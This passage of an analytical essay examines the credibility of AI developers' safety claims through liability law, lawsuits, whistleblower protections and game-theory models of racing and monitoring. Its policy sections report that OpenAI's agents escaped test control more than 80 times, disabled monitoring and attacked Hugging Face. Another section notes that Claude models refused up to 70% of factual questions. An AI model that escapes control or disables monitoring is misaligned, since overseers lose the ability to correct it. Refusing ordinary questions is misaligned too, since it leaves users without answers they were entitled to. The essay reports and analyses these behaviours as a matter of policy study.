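| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $150,000 | Even certainty would not be enough |
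| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion (3% of worldwide revenue) | $75 million | 3.3% |
| California's unfair competition law, if a court counted a million violations | $2.5 billion | $125 million | 2% |

The European figure assumes that the developer also told the lie to the European Commission. The figure in the last row depends on how a court counts violations, because the law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each. Judges and regulators can also impose less than the maximum.

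A listener can use the same reasoning to decide how much to believe a reassurance. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, every developer of a harmless model says it is safe, and the gain from lying is spread evenly across developers from $0 to $100 million. If the expected fine is $50,000, nearly every developer of a dangerous model would lie, so the listener should still put the chance of danger at 20%. If the expected fine is $75 million, only a quarter of them would lie, and the chance falls to about 6%.

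Fining developers for every false statement would also burden honest ones. If a developer's tests detect only half of dangerous models and never flag a harmless one, about 11% of the models it sincerely calls safe will be dangerous. At the European maximum fine and a 5% chance of detection, each reassurance would carry an expected fine of about $8 million, and a developer that expected to gain less than that would not make the statement. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting statements made in good faith. But a company that tests badly may sincerely believe its results, so the exemption should also require the belief to be reasonable.

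### What the state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report, and developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

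*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law forbids developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the changes that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the original maximum would have been too small to deter a lie worth $50 million to a developer.

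SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its ban on false statements about such risks covers overstating them as well as understating them, so a developer that invented one to attract attention would also break the law. The ban doesn't cover most capability claims. For instance, OpenAI's false statement that ten mathematical problems had seen no progress for a decade had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

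The public also can't see the summaries that the law makes large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services about the risks from models they use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law doesn't specify what information about internal use the summaries should contain. A developer could therefore comply with a vague summary that nobody could prove false. Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions, such as how long models run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and would let developers give sensitive answers only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

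Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. SB 53's limits matter less for credibility than for safety, because a law can make a developer's statements more believable without making its models safer. However, a developer that has to describe its safeguards truthfully has some reason to improve them.

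New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, which make lies more likely to be discovered, but a developer could still profit from lying if the fine is smaller than the gain.

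### The European approach

The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that deliberately or negligently break these rules or give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

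A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model covered by the Code's safety chapter. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models, but the Code doesn't specify which details about internal use to include. The Code asks companies to publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

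The European rules therefore punish lies to regulators much more heavily than California's do, but they apply less directly to what a company tells the public. A large fine for misleading the Commission doesn't guarantee that a launch post is accurate. The threat of that fine should make the post more credible if the developer says it gave the Commission the same figures, because the Commission could easily spot a false claim about that.

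### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law bans fraudulent business practices of any kind, so Bonta doesn't have to show that a misleading statement concerned a catastrophe. The older laws also allow remedies beyond a capped fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers risky.

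Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it broke its own internal policies. If he can prove this, the case will test statements about safeguards unusually directly, because a court can compare OpenAI's assurances with its internal records.

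OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that Bonta was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company had identified. He said OpenAI had responded openly, by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Incidents at other companies would help OpenAI argue that such models are hard to contain, but they wouldn't excuse OpenAI for claiming it had contained its own if it knew it hadn't.

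The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in late September. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but otherwise supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. Even with a subpoena, an investigator may not get the full records quickly.

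Four nonprofits had filed a broader case four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The nonprofits want a court order, not a fine. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be hard for groups that mainly allege a danger to everyone.

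### Federal rules on deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product matched a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC's authority therefore covers exaggerated capability claims, which SB 53 mostly does not.

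However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it, so a developer not under such an order has less to fear. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation makes a false statement more likely to be discovered, though it doesn't show that a company has made one.

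### What a share sale adds

Investors can often recover far more in damages than a regulator can impose in fines. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, which tells buyers about its business and risks. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, or omits something the law requires, buyers can sue for their losses without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Suppose investors bought $30 billion of shares in an offering and the price fell 10% when the truth came out. Their claim could be worth up to $3 billion, twice the largest European fine in the earlier example.

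Daily Sabah reported that the preliminary applications OpenAI and Anthropic announced in June 2026 were not yet public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, which required a public prospectus. Readers can compare a prospectus with the company's system cards and its executives' essays. If a risk is prominent in the essays but missing from the prospectus, that would support the suspicion that the company was using the risk for publicity. A serious risk disclosed in the prospectus but not in the system cards would suggest that the company had reassured its customers too much.

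The comparison has to allow for lawyers' tendency to list every danger they can think of, since investors rarely sue a company for warning them too much. A warning of catastrophic harm that every AI developer includes doesn't help readers judge which company is more dangerous. A specific fact, such as the number of times a company lost control of its agents, is more useful.

A company can be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to proceed with a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over its warnings about data security. The investors said Alphabet had presented the danger as hypothetical after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI company would risk a similar lawsuit if it wrote that its agents "could" escape from a test when they already had.

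American courts also distinguish silence from half-truths. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can sue if the omission makes something the company said misleading. An opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. For example, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, while a larger speedup was plausible according to its private analysis. Investors could ask whether a similar sentence in a prospectus was a half-truth. They would find it harder to claim that the August statement had misled them, because METR corrected it publicly two weeks before the shares began trading.

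### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord under which the companies would maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that doesn't intend to comply can therefore sign without risking a legal penalty, so signing is weak evidence that a company will keep its promises.

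A developer can still risk a penalty for what it says about the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI claims its embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord. If a company told customers that it followed the accord when it didn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even though the accord is voluntary. The agency has already done this to companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary scheme for protecting data sent from Europe to the United States. But such a case would be much easier to prove if the company lacked an auditor than if its "internal controls" were inadequate.

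### Protection for insiders

Employees know about events that leave no public trace, so they can raise the chance that the authorities discover a lie. Suppose ten employees know that a safety claim is false and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. If a report always led to the maximum European fine of $1.5 billion, this drop would make lies worth between about $270 million and $980 million to the company newly profitable.

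SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and lawmakers dropped contractors from the bill. Developers may not punish these employees for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include METR or journalists.

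Under federal securities rules, a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an informant can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a large case. An employee who knew of a false safety claim in a prospectus might therefore have better protection, and more to gain from reporting it, than one who knew of a false safety claim in a system card.

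Employees of AI companies had complained about confidentiality agreements well before these disputes. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for exit documents under which departing employees could lose their equity. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers* reports that Altman called the provision a mistake and said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it. Soon afterwards, seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reports that the signatories also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and protection from retaliation. OpenAI replied that its staff were free to criticise it.

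Another case from that year resembled the 2026 dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher, said OpenAI had told him it fired him for raising security concerns with the board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the company also alleged he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denied.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

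Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on its safety teams. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

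OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It later said that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't publish details. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not itself link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

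The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said someone told him on his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

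In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied leaking information about Astra to the press. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR declined to comment.

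Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. A company might withhold details to protect private information, to avoid a lawsuit, or because its reasons were bad. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, but their accounts are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict, and executives and board members would know whether they had approved the contacts. OpenAI could ask someone both sides trust to examine the evidence and report whether the company had treated other employees the same way for similar violations.

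The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever side is right. Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An employee who doesn't know what the three did can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid them all.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside evaluators. Mowshowitz observes that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so the dismissals did not end that relationship, which the researchers had feared might happen. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would reassure employees more than another statement of support, because employees could cite them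 in a dispute.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

If the law punishes false statements, a cautious company may say as little as possible. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially when their views go against prevailing opinion. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger, but a company might still have to spend months in court proving that a statement was reasonable.

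Bonta's case provides some support for the objection. To argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, he cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. According to the Associated Press, he also cites OpenAI's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that a warning or a candid incident report may later help somebody sue.

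However, OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter disclosure. It published embarrassing findings in its report on disabled monitoring in early October, after California had opened an investigation and served its subpoena, although nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

Research on publicly traded companies is also mixed. Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that companies announced large earnings disappointments early about 25% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other results. He attributed this partly to fear of lawsuits, since a company that discloses bad news promptly can't be accused of hiding it. But in 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies sued over their disclosures provided less information afterwards. Liability may therefore encourage companies to disclose problems they know will come out anyway, but make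 them more cautious about forecasts and opinions, which include most statements about catastrophic risk.

Companies also withhold unwelcome findings for reasons unrelated to liability, and repealing penalties for false statements would do little to change that. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* describes reports from 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy. At least two employees reportedly left over the issue. After one resigned, an executive told staff that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on hard subjects.

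Lawmakers can discourage developers from withholding information by requiring disclosure as well as punishing lies. Under SB 53, a large developer that refuses to publish a framework breaks the law, so it can't use silence to avoid the risk of making a false statement. It can still fill the framework with general phrases, but specific questions like those Charnock and colleagues propose would make this harder. For example, a developer required to state how many hours its agents run unsupervised must give a number that an employee or auditor can check against the logs.

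## Warnings between rival developers and rival states

Courts can punish a developer for misleading its customers or investors, but they offer little help to a competitor that suspects deception, and none to a foreign government. Rivals also have the most reason to be suspicious. If OpenAI persuades Anthropic that the next generation of models is too dangerous to train, and Anthropic stops, OpenAI gains an advantage whether or not the warning was true. Governments face the same problem. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected calls for restraint, according to Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

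A lab benefits when a rival slows down, whether or not the danger is real. It therefore has reason to warn about harmless models almost as often as dangerous ones, and such a warning should barely change the rival's mind. The lab could make its warning more credible by stopping work itself, but the rival would then have to check whether it had stopped. Rivals therefore need to verify each other's conduct as well as each other's evidence.

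### Private evidence and the fear of falling behind

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studies two competing labs. Each has its own early warning system, which may give it private evidence of danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). Labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

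A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster that the project would prevent, *D* the damage to the lab, *c* the cost of the project, *k* the further loss if the rival keeps racing, and *q* the chance that the rival joins in. The lab should act if

*pD* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*k*

If *D* is 100, *c* is 10 and *k* is 30, a lab should act once the chance of disaster exceeds 10% if it is sure its rival will join in, or 40% if it is sure its rival won't. If its evidence points to a 30% chance, it should act only if it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to join in. Two labs could each privately hold such evidence and keep racing, because each expects the other to dismiss its warning as a manoeuvre.

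A lab can also undermine trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing only alarming results to make a warning sound more severe. If a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, a single flag should raise the rival's estimate to 82%. If the lab ran ten such tests with independent errors and showed only one that flagged the model, the estimate should rise only to 38%, because at least one of the ten would flag a harmless model 40% of the time. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran will suspect that it left out reassuring results, so omitting them weakens the lab's warning.

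The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. One reason is that a bluff then gains the sender little. If a false warning gains the sender 10 for each month the rival slows down, and the sender loses 30 if exposed, bluffing is worthwhile only if the rival needs more than three months to discover the truth. A lab that will soon have a similar model can repeat the test itself. But the sender would also most fear losing its lead to a lab that close behind.

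The paper also examines whether labs could manipulate current early warning systems, and proposes a simple way to score warnings. It bases the scoring on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that secretly works against its developers.

### Trust and the speed of monitoring

At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a two-firm model to work out what would make such a pause possible.

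Each firm earns more as its technology advances and less as its rival's does. Further development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm can permanently stop development and still earn money from the technology it already has, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. But a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. It also doesn't know whether its rival is rational or what economists call a crazy type, here one that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds *ℓ* = *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability that the rival is rational.

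Two rational firms could agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue until it saw proof that the other had stopped. Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope that the other would notice and follow. The conditions for each are:

- Stopping together: *ℓ* ≥ *A*/*W*
- Stopping first: *ℓ* ≥ *A*/*G*

*A* is what a firm loses if it stops and the rival never does. *W* is what it loses by waiting for proof when the rival has stopped, and *G* is what it gains, compared with an endless race, if it stops first and a rational rival follows.

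If trust is too low for the firms to stop together or for one to stop first, every equilibrium is an endless race and disaster is certain. If trust is high enough for stopping together but not for stopping first, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. If trust is high enough for stopping first, two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability that they do is at most the square of (*A*/*G*)/*ℓ*, a bound that shrinks as trust grows.

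With faster monitoring, a firm loses less by waiting for proof, so *W* falls and firms need more trust to stop together. A rival also follows sooner, so *G* rises and firms need less trust to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the disaster rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. The table treats these as yearly rates and sets each firm's odds that the other is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8%.

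| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 0.08 | 0.35 | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 15 months | 0.12 | 0.14 | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 0.086 | A rational firm may stop first and a rational rival follow, but the chance of an endless race could be as high as 90% |

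As monitoring improves, restraint becomes impossible once the average detection delay falls below about 28 months, and becomes possible again only below about 7 months. Even with instant detection, there would be up to a 30% chance that two rational firms race forever. If each firm were certain that the other was rational, both would eventually stop with any average delay shorter than 15 years.

Faster monitoring does harm only within a fairly narrow range of trust, which in this example is when each firm sees roughly a 7% to 12% chance that the other is rational. With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the range would be about 34% to 42%, which is a more ordinary degree of distrust. The result shows that monitoring can't replace trust, but not that better monitoring would backfire in practice, because nobody can measure trust between AI developers this precisely. Clark (2026) discusses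 the paper in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the motto "trust, but verify".

A rational firm that doesn't believe the technology is dangerous would keep going, just as the crazy type would. A credible warning could therefore make restraint more likely by convincing each firm that the other now has a reason to stop.

### How long a cheat can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a less drastic agreement in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, the two firms can develop at any speed, and can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than capabilities can advance. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, so the firms run no risk if both develop at speed *g* ("pacing").

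Both firms can see the models that customers use, but each can hide a new model for a time *L* before deploying it. During that time a cheat can race while its rival keeps to the agreed speed. The rival responds by racing once it finds out, but it has already fallen behind. For intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if

*B*(*L*) ≤ *P*

*P* is the value of pacing forever, and *B*(*L*) is the value of racing secretly for a time *L* and openly afterwards.

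Suppose progress affects profits at the same yearly rates as before, the discount rate is 0.3, safety research moves at half the maximum speed of capability research, and the disaster rate is 0.15 a year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Keeping to the agreement is then worth *P* = 5.71 times a firm's initial yearly profit, and cheating that stays hidden for *L* years is worth *B*(*L*) = 13.33 − 8.33*e*^(−0.075*L*) times that profit. A firm that could hide its progress for one year would keep to the agreement, because cheating would be worth only 5.60. A firm that could hide it for two years would cheat, because cheating would be worth 6.16. Pacing holds as long as firms can't hide their progress for more than about 14 months.

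| Yearly disaster rate when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None; pacing fails even if detection is almost immediate |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

The tolerable delay rises quickly with the risk, because a firm that cheats also endangers itself. Credible evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for monitoring. If both firms believed that the disaster rate was 0.20 instead of 0.13, they could keep to the agreement with far less information about each other. But both would have to believe it, so a warning would still have to be credible to a rival.

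In this model, a shorter delay never makes restraint harder. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, neither firm doubts the other's rationality, so neither needs to wait for proof of it. But endless racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay is, so faster detection makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

The unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is an example of the gap between internal and public models. Competitors knew about it only because OpenAI chose to announce it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could track internal progress and so shorten the delay before others learn about such models.

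### When revealing a capability makes the race worse

A developer that shows a rival evidence of danger usually also reveals how capable its own model is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that knowing a rival's capability can be harmful. In their model, a team's performance depends on its capability and can be improved by neglecting safety. The team with the best performance wins, and the more it neglected safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.

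Suppose two enemy teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 5, and a team can add at most 1 to its performance by abandoning safety altogether. If both capabilities are public, the leader needs to sacrifice only enough safety to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is half that number, up to 1, so a strong team can be careful. The average risk of disaster is 19% when capabilities are public and 5% when they are private.

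This result depends on the better performer always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. The probability that a state wins is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *d* is its lead in performance and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *d* is 0.5, a state wins 95% of the time when *m* is 6 and 73% when *m* is 2. In their main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

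When luck plays a larger part in the race, states gain less by neglecting safety. The effect is largest for states that know they are almost level, since they were taking the greatest risks. States that know they are far apart also have little reason to cut corners. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore most dangerous between close, bitter rivals in a race where a small lead decides the outcome.

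Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind and sped up its own satellite programme. Secrecy could also cause a race. That same year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bluffed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States rapidly expanded its missile programme. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases show how the mechanisms might work, but they don't test the model, because other causes could explain each one. The missile case still suggests that a developer that exaggerates its lead to discourage a rival could cause the rival to speed up instead.

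The AI race may become more decisive. When developers release new models every four to six weeks, a small lead doesn't last long, which suggests that *m* is moderate. If AI begins to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly and decide the outcome. Warnings would matter most then, but revealing capabilities would also be more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a case in which much more openness would help. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain an advantage by hurrying. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace they would choose together. This depends on their sharing methods as well as the news that somebody has a lead. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this, since labs publish late, hold some research back and can't keep published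 findings from foreign competitors.

A developer that wants to warn a rival should describe the danger as fully as it can while revealing as little as possible about its lead. It could explain how a safeguard failed without publishing the model's best scores. This is harder when the warning is about hacking or weapons, because the danger is the capability itself, and a rival that has to verify the evidence will need many of the details.

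### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o.

OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests but gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's own reasoning models, which refused much less often. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its misalignment tests. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests.

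Anthropic's praise of o3 is unusually good evidence because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor's model. Its criticism of GPT-4o is weaker evidence because it did have a commercial reason to find fault, although OpenAI could check the results and dispute them. Both companies also knew that they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which may have made them more polite.

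The exercise let each company check how the other's released models behaved under tests that the other had not designed. It came close to what the ICML paper recommends, because a company that distrusted a claim about one of these models could run the test itself. It gave no information about unreleased models, the computing power used in training or how fast either company was progressing. Extending the tests to unreleased models would make warnings about them easier to verify, but it would also reveal how far ahead a competitor was. A third-party evaluator could avoid some of this disclosure by running one company's tests on the other's model and reporting only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold.

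### Calls for a slower pace

The proposals of 2026 went beyond testing. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. Amodei's essay followed in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

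A developer gives up little by publicly calling for a slowdown, and competitors can't use the call to verify anything. A company that expects to lose the race would have good reason to make one, as would a company that wants to keep its lead. Because the leading developers made such calls at about the same time, each could at least infer that the others might accept an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the calls may have raised trust slightly without improving monitoring.

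The White House accord doesn't fill the gap because, as Gan points out, it sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrative rather than a forecast, since they rest on another group's guess that development at full speed carries a 75% risk. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

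METR may be the closest thing competing developers have to a shared monitor, because it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Competitors could see from its November reports roughly how fast Anthropic was moving. If the two companies agreed on a pace, METR could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to it without revealing any secrets. But METR has narrower access at OpenAI than at Anthropic, and the companies have not agreed on a pace.

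### The channel between the United States and China

Bessent's objection would still apply if every American developer slowed down. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. If they are right, the two governments could avoid a race by finding a way to verify each other's restraint.

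Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that a race would then risk war, loss of control of the AI and the end of democracy in the winning country, so a rational government should want to avoid racing. They also think verification is feasible because a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This looks weaker now that commercial companies are building the most capable systems and selling access to them. An inspector who found a large data centre couldn't tell from its size whether it was serving customers or training a more powerful model.

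The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The two sides described the talks differently. The United States said both had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported that China's government said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

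The incident channel is likely to work best when both sides want the truth known. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government would want to show that it had not ordered an attack, and the Chinese government would want to avoid retaliating by mistake. When their interests align this closely, even a statement without proof can be informative. The United States could make its account more credible by sending logs that Chinese investigators could compare with records from the affected computers.

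The dialogue is much less useful for checking whether either country is slowing down. Nothing the two governments have announced gives either of them access to the other's laboratories, data centres or unreleased models. If a Chinese official said that a company had paused training, the Americans would have to rely on their intelligence services or wait for the company's next release. The wait could last many months, and for much of that time neither government could tell whether the other country's developers had paused or were still training in secret.

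## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. It said Mythos was so good at finding software flaws and building working attacks on them that maintainers of important software needed a head start on criminals. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Critics called the announcement marketing, as they had with GPT-2, but this time independent testers soon began to publish results.

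### What Anthropic claimed on the first day

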